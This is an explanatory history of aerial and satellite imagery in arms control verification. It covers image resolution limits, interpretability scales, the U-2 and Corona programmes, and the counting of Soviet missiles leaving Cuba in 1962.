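# Aerial and satellite imagery in arms control verification, from the U-2 to proposals for AI compute

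## What aerial and satellite pictures can show, and what verification asks of them

Arms control verification means judging whether a state is keeping an agreement that limits its weapons. Since the 1960s, much of the evidence has come from remote sensing, which uses cameras, heat sensors and radar on aircraft and satellites to gather information from a distance. The United States began photographing the Soviet Union from orbit in 1960, and in 1972 the two countries signed their first nuclear missile treaties that relied on each side's own satellites for verification (the treaties call these "national technical means"). Governments, international inspectors and private analysts have since used such pictures to look for missile silos, nuclear plants and, most recently, the large data centres where companies train artificial intelligence.

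Aerial and satellite pictures can be taken without sending foreign inspectors into a country, but they record only what is in the open when the camera passes.

### Monitoring, verification and the trouble with inspectors

Specialists distinguish monitoring from verification. Monitoring is collecting evidence about what another state is doing, for instance by photographing a missile base or recording tremors in the ground. Verification is judging from that evidence whether the state is keeping an agreement. Monitoring uses the ordinary instruments of espionage. In *The technology of verification*, a 1985 chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Allan Krass called verification the "junior partner of military intelligence" and observed that engineers had designed very few of the devices with treaties in mind.

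Better instruments reduce doubt, but someone must still decide how much doubt is acceptable. Daley (2026) illustrates this in *Proving the Negative* with the talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so some events would require on-site inspection. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, rather than results from seismology. The two sides also had other disagreements, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

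On-site inspections, in which foreign or international inspectors visit the place in question, can settle questions that a seismograph or a camera cannot. Governments have long resisted them, often for reasons that had little to do with cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, found one such reason in British papers from the early 1930s, when the great powers were discussing general disarmament. The Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how far its stocks of war material had run down. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. A 1951 CIA report described the same problem in the Cold War, when more thorough inspections would have let the Soviet Union hide less but made the United States reveal more. A Soviet disarmament proposal at the United Nations in 1959 conceded that inspections, though necessary, would reveal information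 harmful to security.

Overhead pictures offered a partial way round this. They could show an airfield or a missile base without letting a foreign officer walk through it, but they can also expose weak points and help an enemy choose targets.

### How sharp a picture from orbit can be

Ground resolution is the size of the smallest detail on the ground that an image can show. At a resolution of 1 m, two objects less than about a metre apart appear as one.

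Physics sets a floor under this number. A mirror of limited width cannot focus light to a perfect point, because light waves spread after they meet an edge, an effect that physicists call diffraction. Each point on the ground therefore becomes a small disc in the image, and when two discs overlap too far, no analyst can separate them. The smallest separation that survives is about

ground resolution = 1.22 × wavelength × distance ÷ mirror width

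If a satellite 250 km above its target has a mirror 2.4 m wide, the size of the one in the Hubble Space Telescope, and photographs in green light with a wavelength of 550 nanometres (billionths of a metre), the blur is 1.22 × 0.00000055 m × 250,000 m ÷ 2.4 m, or about 7 cm. Doubling the distance doubles the blur, and doubling the mirror's width halves it, so operators of spy satellites want large mirrors and low orbits. They cannot go very low, because even the thin air at 150 km slows a satellite and drags it down.

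Real pictures are less sharp than the theoretical limit on resolution. Krass, in the SIPRI chapter, added about 1 cm for the camera's unsteadiness and 5 to 10 cm for the shimmer of the atmosphere, and concluded that a Hubble-sized mirror 200 km up would resolve 10 to 15 cm on a clear day. That is too coarse to read car number plates, despite the old story that spy satellites can, but probably fine enough to tell one make of car from another. William Colby, a former director of the CIA, said that you could see the tanks and the artillery but "may not quite see the insignia on the fellow's uniform".

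Sharper pictures also cover less ground. Krass calculated that a camera of this quality, at 200 km, would capture a patch of ground only 800 m wide on a strip of film 23 cm across, so its operators have to know where to point it. An undeclared site, meaning a facility that a state should have reported under an agreement but did not, usually has to be found first in a wider, blurrier picture or through other intelligence.

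For decades outsiders could only estimate how much detail the best American satellites captured. Then, on 30 August 2019, President Donald Trump posted on Twitter a photograph of an Iranian launch pad on which a rocket had exploded. Commercial satellites had already photographed the accident. According to Spaceflight Now's *Surveillance photos reveal apparent explosion on Iranian launch pad*, Planet's small satellites resolve objects about 3 m across, and Maxar's WorldView-2 resolves objects about 46 cm across. Trump's picture was so much sharper that some experts at first doubted it came from a satellite, as Brumfiel (2022) recalled in *Trump tweeted an image from a spy satellite, declassified document shows*. Amateur satellite-watchers soon traced it to USA 224, an American reconnaissance satellite launched in 2011.

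Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, put the resolution of that picture at 10 cm or better, about three times sharper than the 30 cm of most high-resolution commercial satellites. They write that the fleet's capabilities had been unknown until then. That is true officially, but the figure is at the sharp end of the range Krass had calculated from published optics 34 years earlier, and a foreign government could have made the same calculation. Commercial images are also getting closer to that resolution. Maxar and Airbus sell images that software has sharpened to what the companies describe as the equivalent of 15 cm, and in 2021 the American regulator licensed a new company, Albedo, to collect and sell 10 cm images from a very low orbit.

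### What an analyst can recognise

Contrast, shadow and haze, as well as ground resolution, affect what an analyst can identify in a picture. American imagery analysts therefore rate pictures on the National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale (NIIRS), which runs from 0 (useless) to 9. Each level has a list of tasks that an analyst should be able to do with a picture of that quality, and the Federation of American Scientists' *National Image Interpretability Rating Scales* gives the corresponding ground resolutions.

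Two levels of the scale matter a good deal for missile treaties. At level 4, with a resolution of 1.2 to 2.5 m, an analyst can detect an open missile silo door. At level 3, between 2.5 and 4.5 m, an analyst can detect the support vehicles at a base for mobile missiles or, with radar images, the vehicles and equipment at a fixed missile site. Morić and Korda take level 3 as good enough for spotting the trucks and cranes that load a missile into its silo. Detecting open silo doors and vehicles requires far less detail than the 2019 photograph shows, and is well within the reach of commercial satellites. Seeing the hinge mechanism of a silo door requires level 7 (20 to 40 cm), and reading the registration numbers of trucks requires level 9 (under 10 cm).

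Noticing that something is there takes much less detail than saying what it is. An American government table from 1996, which Morić and Korda reprint, gives the resolution that analysts need for each step:

| Target | Detect it | Recognise its general type | Identify it precisely | Describe it and count its equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile site | 3 m | 1.5 m | 0.6 m | 0.3 m |
| Aircraft | 4.5 m | 1.5 m | 1 m | 0.15 m |
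| Vehicle | 1.5 m | 0.6 m | 0.3 m | 0.06 m |

These figures are rules of thumb. The table gives 1.5 m as the resolution needed to detect a vehicle, but under NIIRS, vehicles at missile bases can be detected in pictures two or three times coarser. This is probably because an analyst who already knows the base knows what the blobs beside the silo should be.

### Timing, darkness and cloud

Revisit time is the interval between two looks at the same place. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes. The Earth turns about 22.5 degrees in that time, so the next pass runs over different ground. A single satellite may need several days to cover a region strip by strip.

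Satellite orbits are predictable, so a state could hide work by starting it just after a satellite passes. American engineers at Sandia National Laboratories estimated that a crew needs about 12 hours to load a Russian SS-18 missile into its silo. As Morić and Korda point out, the time between images therefore has to be shorter than the time the work takes. Operators achieve this with constellations of small, cheap satellites, which already photograph the whole planet daily and some places several times a day. In *Toward Nuclear Disarmament*, Göttsche and Glaser (2021) call further gains in resolution "no longer critical" for monitoring nuclear sites and consider frequent revisits the important change.

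Ordinary cameras need sunlight and a clear sky. The light is poor at high latitudes for much of the year, and some regions are cloudy for long periods. Two other kinds of sensor help in these conditions.

Thermal infrared sensors record the heat that objects give off, so they work at night. This radiation rises steeply with temperature, and an object at 84 °C emits about twice as much as it does at 20 °C. The sensors are therefore good at finding power stations, reactors and the warm water that reactors discharge into rivers. Their pictures are coarse, partly because heat from an object at room temperature has a wavelength near 10 micrometres, almost twenty times that of green light. By the formula above, a mirror that can resolve 7 cm in green light can resolve only about 1.3 m in thermal infrared from the same height. Engineers also cannot pack heat detectors as densely as the grains on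 photographic film. Krass estimated in 1985 that the best thermal images would be about 100 times coarser than the best photographs.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out microwave pulses and records the echoes, so it works at night and through most cloud. Microwaves are so long that an ordinary radar in orbit would produce very coarse images. At a wavelength of 3 cm, an antenna 3 m wide and 500 km away could not separate objects less than 6 km apart. A SAR satellite collects echoes along a stretch of its path, and a computer combines them as if one antenna many kilometres long had received them. The sharpest commercial systems have a resolution of 25 to 30 cm. Metal reflects radar strongly, so cranes and large vehicles stand out, and comparing images from two passes can show that something has moved. SAR images look little like photographs, and interpreting them is a separate skill.

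Roofs, earth and deep water still hide objects from cameras. Camouflage is less reliable, because living leaves reflect near-infrared light much more strongly than green paint does, and film or sensors that record this light show the difference.

### Four tests for an agreement

Pictures can verify an agreement only if analysts can see what it forbids, distinguish it from what it permits, count it, and do all this in time for the other side to respond. The last requirement concerns breakout, a rapid move past a treaty's limits before others can react. Whether detection comes in time depends as much on the weapon as on the satellite, since slower detection can be enough when a violation takes years to complete.

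These tests applied before satellites existed. Between the world wars the great powers limited their battleships by treaty without inspections, relying on spies and newspapers for the kind of information that cameras would later provide. Coe and Vaynman explain that this was enough because battleships were enormous, took years to build in open shipyards, and had guns and armour that set them apart from merchant vessels. An observer could miss a small excess in tonnage, but the British Admiralty did not think a small excess mattered, and in 1932 it judged inspection of ship numbers and gun sizes "clearly unnecessary".

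The same governments also discussed limits on air forces but reached no agreement. Anyone could see and count aeroplanes on an airfield, but a factory for commercial aircraft could quickly switch to military ones, and airliners themselves might become bombers. Aircraft therefore passed the tests of seeing and counting but failed those of telling apart and timing, and the proposal failed as a result.

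### Why some weapons suit the camera

Two ideas from political science explain much of this pattern. Arming is expensive, and rivals could both be better off if they agreed to stop, but they seldom agree. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because the access that reassures one side exposes the other. Fear of cheating cannot be the whole reason, since a state could always open its territory to prove its good faith. But an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it.

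They work this out in a mathematical model of two states, one of which is tempted to arm. An agreement without inspectors can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S and G stand for longer expressions in the original. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. λ is the chance that a secret programme produces a weapon in a given period, G is what the weapon would be worth to a cheating state compared with being caught, k is the programme's cost, and δ, a number a little below 1, discounts the future. On the left, S is the value the agreement saves by avoiding an arms race, which the other state can give as a reward for compliance. A cheating state loses that reward if the weapon succeeds and becomes known, or if its rival detects the programme earlier. τ is the chance of this early detection by the rival's own means.

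Better satellites raise τ, and therefore the left-hand side of the inequality. If τ is still too low, the rival needs inspectors, whose presence raises the chance of detection but also weakens the host in any later conflict. If the access needed to reassure one side would weaken the other too much, no agreement is possible. Nobody has measured S or G for a real state, so the inequality is more useful for organising past cases than for predicting new ones.

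Governments have weighed these two concerns before. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own soil. The 1987 treaty allowed narrower inspections. One device checked whether a missile leaving a factory was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

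A rival explanation puts domestic politics first. Nancy Gallagher, whose history of nuclear verification Daley draws on, shows that opponents of a test ban could treat any remaining way to cheat as disqualifying. Coe and Vaynman reply that opponents can raise this objection because states refuse the monitoring that would satisfy them. Both explanations can be true of the same negotiation, and the 1963 dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections fits either.

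Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, extended the argument by asking which technologies make the problem worst. They look at how easily an observer can distinguish a weapon from civilian goods, and at how thoroughly the technology is integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. Verification is hardest when a weapon resembles civilian goods and the technology is widespread, because observers have to get closer to be sure, and getting closer reveals a great deal besides the weapon.

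Missile silos are relatively easy to identify in aerial and satellite pictures. An American Minuteman silo is a shaft about 24 m deep and 7.6 m wide, and digging it leaves some 1,100 cubic metres of earth on the surface. A silo cannot be moved, is usually far from a city, and has no civilian counterpart. Missiles were harder to recognise in the early 1960s, when the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and tested missiles with the same boosters from the same facilities. An American proposal of 1964 to freeze missile numbers failed. By the early 1970s missiles sat in silos while space rockets still stood on large, well-known pads, and the superpowers reached an agreement. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the change. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to missiles and space rockets becoming more different, which would mean that sharper cameras alone could not have saved the 1964 proposal.

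Fermenters, the vessels used to grow microbes, are among the harder things to verify. Daley notes that the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons agents. Fermenters stand indoors, so even a satellite with a resolution of 1 cm would photograph only the roof. An inspector who went inside might learn a company's production secrets and still have to sample the contents to know what the vessel was for. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no standing international system of verification. Talks to add one broke down partly over commercial confidentiality, but also over biodefence programmes and export controls.

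## The U-2 and Corona, 1955–1961: aerial inspection refused, then done in secret

The idea that two rivals might agree to photograph each other is older than the satellites they later used. On 21 July 1955, at a summit in Geneva with the Soviet, British and French leaders, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange complete blueprints of their military establishments. Each country would also provide facilities from which the other's aircraft could photograph whatever they chose and take the pictures home to study. The plan became known as Open Skies.

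### Eisenhower's offer and the Soviet refusal

In his *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference* (1955), Eisenhower argued that aerial photography would protect both countries against a great surprise attack and so make later agreements easier. He did not present the plan as a way to check disarmament, and he conceded that nobody had yet found an inspection method that could make certain a country had got rid of its nuclear weapons.

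His Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, explained the reasoning to the National Security Council a week later. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), Dulles believed that no state would start a nuclear war unless it was certain of escaping retaliation. Neither side could be certain of that if it couldn't prepare an attack unseen. Some Americans disliked the plan too. Senator William Knowland imagined hundreds of Soviet planes dropping nuclear bombs during their "peaceful" reconnaissance. Dulles replied that the flights would need relatively few aircraft.

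Khrushchev refused within hours, over the conference buffet. Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador in Moscow, recorded the exchange in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (Bohlen, 1955). Khrushchev objected that the flights would merely confirm the fragmentary information that each side's spies already had, and that they would leave armaments as they were or even allow them to grow. Eisenhower told Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, that during the war he would have given a great many rubles for good aerial photographs of the enemy. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that this was true in wartime.

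The Soviet government had its own inspection plan, with observers at ports, railway junctions and airfields. Eisenhower thought it impractical because it needed so many inspectors, but he offered to accept it if Khrushchev accepted the flights. Khrushchev did not answer the offer, but he explained that the Soviet plan was meant to reveal any forward movement of troops. Eisenhower concluded that the Russians were preoccupied with land warfare, so each government had proposed to watch for the kind of attack it feared most.

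The Soviet objection about spying was partly justified. Soviet security services hid even basic facts about the country, while foreigners could learn a good deal about American bases from maps and newspapers, so Washington would have learned much more than Moscow from an equal exchange of pictures. When the United States did photograph the Soviet Union, one of the greatest benefits was that the Defense Department found many new targets and located them precisely, according to *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1992). This is an example of the trade-off between reassurance and exposure that Coe and Vaynman describe.

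Khrushchev also called the offer propaganda. Pedlow and Welzenbach, who wrote the CIA's own history of the programme with full access to its records, believe that Eisenhower sincerely wanted a substitute for secret flights. But he had prepared for a refusal. Engineers were already building the U-2 spy plane, and he said he would give the proposal "one shot" and then fly the aircraft.

The Soviet Union softened its position slightly in 1957, when its delegate to disarmament talks in London offered aerial photography of limited zones. The press report *Russian Plan* listed these as including eastern Siberia, Kamchatka and Sakhalin on the Soviet side and Alaska and the western United States on the American side. The two sides did not agree, and Open Skies lapsed until a 1992 treaty revived it.

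### The U-2 over the Soviet Union

The U-2 was a jet with the long wings of a glider. On its first missions over the Soviet Union it flew above 69,000 feet (21 km), higher than Soviet fighters could reach. The CIA says its camera could show objects about 60 cm across from such heights. Eisenhower had the CIA fly the aircraft unarmed, with civilian pilots, because he considered flights by military planes too provocative.

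Eisenhower approved the overflights based on two assurances from the CIA. Officials told him that Soviet radar would probably not track the aircraft, and the director, Allen Dulles, told him that no pilot would survive a crash, so the United States could deny responsibility. In May 1956, the CIA's own scientists had warned that Soviet radar would detect the aircraft, though they doubted it could track the plane consistently, but their study had little effect on the managers.

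The first U-2 flight over Soviet territory left Wiesbaden in West Germany on 4 July 1956 and photographed the naval shipyards at Leningrad. The second, a day later, passed over Moscow. On 10 July the Soviet government sent a protest note that described much of both routes, though it blamed a twin-engined American bomber. Washington replied, truthfully, that no American "military planes" had flown there. Interpreters found tiny images of Soviet fighters on the film, some climbing towards the U-2 and others falling away.

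Eisenhower told Allen Dulles that he had "lost enthusiasm" for the flights. He admitted that if the Soviet Union did the same to the United States "the reaction would be drastic". He also worried that Americans would be shocked to learn that their government had broken international law. From then on he authorised every flight himself and often went months without approving any. In four years U-2s made 24 deep flights over the Soviet Union, the last unsuccessful, and photographed about 3.4 million square kilometres, or 15 per cent of the country.

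### Counting bombers that were not there

That small share was enough to settle an argument about how many bombers the Soviet Union had. In 1955 observers reported more than 30 of a new Soviet heavy bomber, the Bison, at an air show. They had actually seen ten aircraft, which circled out of sight and flew past again. The US Air Force came to believe that the Soviet Union had nearly 100, and its chief of staff told senators that the Soviet Union already had more Bisons than the United States had B-52s, the American equivalent.

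The July 1956 flights photographed nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons. The aircraft might have been elsewhere at the time, but heavy bombers need large bases with long runways, so their absence from all nine was hard to reconcile with a fleet of 100. The White House used the pictures to turn down the Air Force's requests for extra B-52s.

The CIA published lower estimates in November 1956 but could not tell Congress why. It did not name its source, and some members suspected that the White House had ordered the reduction to save money. The photographs were secret, so they could persuade only the president and the few others allowed to see them.

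U-2 photographs also played a small part in checking the informal halt to nuclear testing that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union observed from late 1958. They showed no sign that the Soviet Union had broken it, but this was weak reassurance, because the flights covered so little of the country and a small underground explosion may leave nothing for a camera to record.

On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down a U-2 near Sverdlovsk. Washington first put out its prepared story that the aircraft had been studying the weather. In 1956 two of Eisenhower's scientific advisers, James Killian and Edwin Land, had urged officials to admit the flights if an aircraft was ever lost and to say that they guarded against surprise attack, but nobody took up the idea. The weather story collapsed because the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, was alive in Soviet hands. A summit meeting planned for that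 month collapsed too. The new Secretary of State, Christian Herter, then defended the flights on the ground that the Soviet Union kept its borders closed and had refused Open Skies. Soviet Weekly (1960) retorted that Herter thought it "unacceptable" for Soviet defence secrets to stay out of the Pentagon's reach. Eisenhower forbade any more flights over the Soviet Union.

### How Corona took and returned its film

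Corona, a joint project of the CIA and the Air Force, was nearly ready to replace the U-2. It put a film camera into a polar orbit about 185 km up. The satellite could not transmit its pictures, so it had to send the film back to Earth.

Steury (2007) describes the film's recovery in *A Tribute to the People of the Air Force Satellite Control Facility*, a pamphlet for the National Reconnaissance Office, the American agency that runs spy satellites. The satellite first tilted 60 degrees downwards and released a capsule containing the exposed film. Small rockets spun the capsule to keep it steady, a larger one slowed it so that it fell out of orbit, and others then stopped most of the spin. The capsule dropped its heat shield and opened a small parachute, then a large one. A cargo plane trailing a hook caught it in mid-air over the Pacific. If any step went wrong, the Air Force would probably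 lose the film.

Corona began launching in 1959 and made more than a dozen attempts, many of which went wrong, before it recovered any film. Richard Bissell, the CIA official in charge, complained that a pilot could come back from a bad test flight and describe the fault, whereas engineers had to guess what had happened to a lost satellite from its radio signals. The Corona satellite launched on 18 August 1960 was the first to carry a camera into orbit and work throughout. A plane caught its film capsule on the third try.

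Corona's method of catching film capsules in mid-air came from Genetrix, an Air Force programme that had sent camera balloons across the Soviet Union early in 1956. Steury dismisses the balloons' film as showing vast stretches of forest and farmland of no intelligence value. Pedlow and Welzenbach disagree, because analysts later compared those pictures with new ones of the same places and could see where construction had begun.

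The first Corona film covered more than 4.2 million square kilometres of Soviet territory, more than all the U-2 flights together (American Society for Photogrammetry and Remote Sensing, 1997). The satellite used about 900 m of film, while the U-2s had used 390 km. After three more failures, the next successful mission carried twice as much film and covered more than twice the area.

| | 24 U-2 flights, 1956–60 | First successful Corona mission, August 1960 | Next successful Corona mission |
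|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet territory covered | 3.4 million km² | 4.3 million km² | 9.8 million km² |
| Share of the country | 15% | 19% | 44% |
| Smallest detail shown | about 0.6 m | about 12 m | about 10 m |

Corona's first pictures were about twenty times less sharp than the U-2's. Its camera was about nine times farther from the ground, which alone would explain a ninefold loss. The rest of the difference came from the camera, the film and the difficulty of keeping a fast-moving satellite steady. (Steury also gives a resolution of 30 m for the first pictures, which does not fit the 40 feet, or 12 m, that he and the Society report for the first cameras.) Engineers improved the system, and by its last flights in 1972 Corona resolved about 1.8 m. An average picture covered a strip of ground roughly 16 km by 190 km.

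### The missile gap

Soviet bombers were based at large airfields, most of which were already on American target lists, but missiles could be anywhere in the Soviet Union. In 1957 Soviet engineers tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and Khrushchev boasted of a long lead. Many Americans concluded that their country had fallen behind, and politicians began to speak of a "missile gap".

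U-2 pilots searched long stretches of railway, on the reasoning that such heavy missiles would have to travel by train, and found none outside the known test sites. In May 1960 Allen Dulles told Congress that the Soviet programme was orderly and not a crash effort. Eisenhower used the same evidence to resist pressure to build more liquid-fuelled missiles, which were becoming obsolete, before better ones were ready. But the flights had missed 85 per cent of the country, and anyone who believed in the missile gap could argue that the missiles were there. According to Steury, national intelligence estimates in 1959 and 1960 put the number of operational Soviet intercontinental missiles as high as 300. Corona pictures from 1960 and 1961 reduced the estimate to 25, and within another year American intelligence had settled on four.

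If the Soviet Union had scattered ten launch sites at random, pictures of 15 per cent of the country would have missed all ten about one time in five (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20). Pictures of 44 per cent would have missed them all about one time in 300. The true odds were different, because real sites followed the railways and cloud hid part of every strip, but wider coverage still made it less likely that the pictures would miss every site. To show that a large force does not exist, an analyst needs pictures of nearly the whole country. They must also be recent, since a U-2 picture from 1956 could not show what engineers had built by 1960.

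Coarse pictures were enough to find launch sites, which are much bigger than missiles. The first Corona film showed 20 anti-aircraft missile sites, although its resolution was four times coarser than the 3 m that the American table of 1996 recommends for detecting a missile site. Analysts presumably recognised the layout of roads and clearings, since the missiles themselves would have been invisible. Sites for intercontinental missiles were larger still. Film reached Washington several days after a satellite exposed it. That would have been too late to warn of a surprise attack, which was Eisenhower's original purpose, but it was soon enough to follow construction that took months.

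Sharpness mattered once analysts had found something and needed to identify it. From about 1962 they watched new missile installations spread from Tallinn, in Estonia, across the north-west of the Soviet Union. The CIA thought these were long-range defences against bombers, and the Air Force thought they could shoot down ballistic missiles. Cloud spoiled the satellite pictures, and interpreters insisted they needed a resolution of 30 to 45 cm to settle the question. Five years later the agencies were still arguing. The United States had meanwhile divided the work between two satellites. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* explains that Corona found the targets, and a sharper satellite called Gambit, first launched in 1963, photographed a small number of them in detail.

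Corona may not deserve all the credit that Steury gives it. His pamphlet is a tribute to the people who operated the satellites, and in 1961 the CIA also had an agent, Colonel Oleg Penkovsky, inside Soviet military intelligence. But the pictures let analysts look for the missile sites themselves instead of relying on what a spy had heard about the size of the force.

### Airspace and orbit

In August 1960 the *New York Times* ran two stories side by side on its front page, one about a Soviet court sentencing Powers to ten years for espionage and the other about an American plane catching a capsule from space. The newspaper did not know that the capsule came from a spy satellite, because the Air Force had disguised the Corona launches as a scientific programme called Discoverer.

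Powers had broken the settled rule that a state controls the airspace above its territory and that foreign aircraft need permission to enter it. No comparable rule covered satellites, and no treaty set the height at which airspace ended. The Soviet Union was poorly placed to demand such a rule, since Sputnik had crossed the United States and many other countries without permission in 1957. It also soon had its own spy satellites to protect. Soviet engineers recovered an object from orbit on 20 August 1960, two days after the launch of the first successful Corona camera, and in July 1962 they launched a photographic satellite that, like Corona, returned its film by capsule.

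American pilots continued to fly U-2s elsewhere, including over Cuba in 1962, at the risk of being shot down. Satellites crossed the same borders every day. Neither superpower discussed its own in public, but each came to tolerate the other's. In 1972 they promised in writing not to interfere with the satellites each used to check the other's missiles.

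## Cuba, 1962: photographs in place of inspectors

On 14 October 1962 a U-2 photographed Soviet medium-range ballistic missiles in western Cuba. The confrontation that followed brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war, and the terms that ended it provided for inspectors. On 27 October President John F. Kennedy offered to lift the naval blockade of Cuba, which Washington called a quarantine, and promise not to invade the island if the Soviet Union removed the missiles and allowed proper verification. Khrushchev accepted the next day. In his letter, which the State Department has published, he said he was ready to let United Nations representatives "verify the dismantling of these means".

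Nobody had consulted Fidel Castro, the Cuban premier, on whose territory the inspectors would work. U Thant, the acting Secretary-General of the United Nations, flew to Havana on 30 October to win his consent. U Thant wanted to send 50 military officers to check the dismantling, according to a news report of the time retold by Realtime1960s. Castro rejected any UN supervision as an invasion of Cuban sovereignty and made five demands, including an end to American flights through Cuban airspace and an American withdrawal from the naval base at Guantánamo Bay. According to *Unsung Mediator*, a history of U Thant's part in the crisis, Castro would not even let him leave one or two aides behind.

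Soviet officers were more accommodating. The general in charge of the missiles gave U Thant a timetable for their removal and invited him to visit a site. U Thant declined on his military adviser's advice, saying that the general's word was enough. Back in New York, he told the American negotiators that UN inspection was impossible while the Cubans were in this mood. The *Handwritten Note* (1962) of that conversation also records that no Cuban had been near the missile sites, where Russians did all the work. In *Circular telegram 807, October 31*, the State Department asked its embassies to get friendly governments to threaten Cuba with a break in diplomatic relations, but Castro still refused inspection.

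### From the launch sites to the open sea

American aircraft were already photographing the missile sites. They needed nobody's consent, though they risked being shot at. U-2s flew high, while Navy and Air Force jets flew low, sometimes at 200 feet (60 m). On 29 October, low-level pictures showed Soviet crews at San Cristóbal, in western Cuba, removing missiles and the erectors that raise them for launch, according to captions by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. Kennedy then suspended the flights while U Thant was in Havana.

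The flights resumed on 1 November after a short pause. According to the Navy Department Library's *The Naval Quarantine of Cuba, 1962*, an official report by the chief of naval operations, they showed that Soviet crews had dismantled, or were dismantling, every known medium-range site and had apparently bulldozed the launch pads. The missiles had disappeared during the pause, and nobody in Washington knew where they were.

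A photograph dated 2 November 1962, held by the Naval History and Heritage Command, shows crews at Mariel, west of Havana, preparing missile equipment for loading, with three Soviet ships in port. By 5 November, low-level aircraft were photographing the missiles on their way to the ships. The next day, a jet photographed six missile transporters at the port of Casilda, with the jet's shadow visible in the corner of the frame.

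The flights were dangerous. A Soviet anti-aircraft missile had shot down a U-2 on 27 October, killing its pilot. On 5 November two MiG fighters chased a pair of low-flying Navy jets, and on 6 November a U-2 pilot turned back after detecting an anti-aircraft battery's guidance radar. The US military then relied more on low-level flights, which anti-aircraft missiles could not easily hit.

Pictures of a crowded dock could not show that the missiles had left Cuba. Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet negotiator in New York, offered his government's photographs of the dismantling and, more usefully, a list of the ships carrying the missiles. American vessels could then come alongside and count the missiles on the high seas, where Castro had no say. In *Telegram from Soviet envoy in New York V.V. Kuznetsov*, Kuznetsov (1962) told Moscow that American ships would come close enough to see and photograph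 the missiles, and that unarmed helicopters would do so if the sea was too rough.

Moscow named nine ships, six of which had already sailed when the Navy received its orders on 7 November. Several did not take the agreed route, and the chief of naval operations told his commander, "Don't wait -- go find them." On 8 November the destroyer *Perry* caught up with the *Volgoles* and signalled, "Show me your missiles, please. I must see them." The captain answered that he could not. Two destroyers trailed the *Volgoles* overnight, and in the morning its crew rolled back the canvas. The master of the *Komsomol* also refused until he had asked his government for instructions.

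| Ship | Missiles counted | What the Navy saw |
|---|---|---|
| *Anosov* | 8 | Crew partly uncovered them |
| *Komsomol* | 8 | Crew first offered the nose and tail of one, later removed all the canvas |
| *Volgoles* | 7 | Crew refused on 8 November, uncovered several the next day |
| *Kurchatov* | 6 | The Navy photographed the ship at sea by 8 November but did not intercept it until 11 November |
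| *Polzunov* | 5 | Crew removed covers on request |
| *Divnogorsk* | 4 | Crew removed the outer covers |
| *Labinsk* | 2 | Crew removed the canvas from a third of their length |
| *Bratsk* | 2 | Crew removed the outer covers |
| *Alapayevsk* | 0 | Rocket technicians and vehicles on deck |
| **Total** | **42** | |

Each missile had a second, watertight cover under its canvas, and Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, told the Navy not to ask the crews to break it. The sailors were therefore counting long cylinders without nose cones, which one pilot estimated at about 17 m. An empty casing would have looked much the same. Earlier photographs made it harder to substitute empty casings because they showed missiles being moved from the launch sites to the docks, though with a gap at the end of October.

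Nuclear warheads give off neutrons, which a camera cannot detect, so the Navy also flew a helicopter with a neutron detector over the *Bratsk*. The first readings were inconclusive. A second flight over the *Bratsk* and one over the *Polzunov* detected nothing, and the Navy cancelled the remaining flights. The missiles travelled without their nose cones, where the warheads would sit, so the readings did not establish where the warheads were.

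Even this limited inspection caused a dispute. Moscow complained that American destroyers had gone beyond the agreed photography by asking three captains to open their holds and threatening force, according to the State Department's *Telegram 1709 from USUN, November 9*. The Navy replied that it could not confirm the incident. One of the three ships, the *Aleksandrovsk*, was not on the list of missile carriers, but two months later American analysts had reason to regret not having looked at it more closely.

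### What a count of departures can prove

The total matched the figure of 42 that Kuznetsov had given before the ships were inspected. Kennedy said in *President Kennedy's Statement on Cuba, November 20, 1962* (Kennedy, 1962) that the Soviet figure also "closely corresponded to our information". On 30 October the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, had put the number of medium-range missiles higher, at 48, and estimated a further 24 or perhaps 32 intermediate-range missiles, which were larger and could fly farther.

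None of the larger missiles seems to have reached Cuba. According to a CIA memorandum of 29 October, interpreters had seen very little equipment at the three sites prepared for them, and pilots had photographed the freighter *Poltava* turning back with launch rings for these missiles on board. The Chiefs had probably estimated how many of the larger missiles the sites would hold once complete. They may have arrived at 48 medium-range missiles in the same way, in which case none were missing. But the Navy's observations at sea could not show whether the difference of six came from an error in Washington's estimate or from missiles hidden in a cave.

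To know how many missiles remained in Cuba, the United States needed to know how many had arrived and how many had left. American sailors counted only the departures. Washington had only a Soviet statement and its own estimates for the arrivals. If Moscow had secretly kept six missiles, it could still have declared 42 and shipped 42, and the count would have been the same. The inspection could have caught the Soviets shipping fewer missiles than they declared, but not leaving missiles out of the declaration.

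On 31 October the chief of naval operations predicted that observers would see missiles leave, that "some missiles and equipment will still remain", and that Moscow would dismiss any later photograph of a missile in Cuba as one taken before the withdrawal. According to Coleman's *The Missiles of November, December, January, February*, CIA director John McCone warned Kennedy and former president Eisenhower on 17 November that the United States still had a "missiles in Cuba" problem. McCone feared that Soviet anti-aircraft missiles could keep the U-2s away while new ballistic missiles came in.

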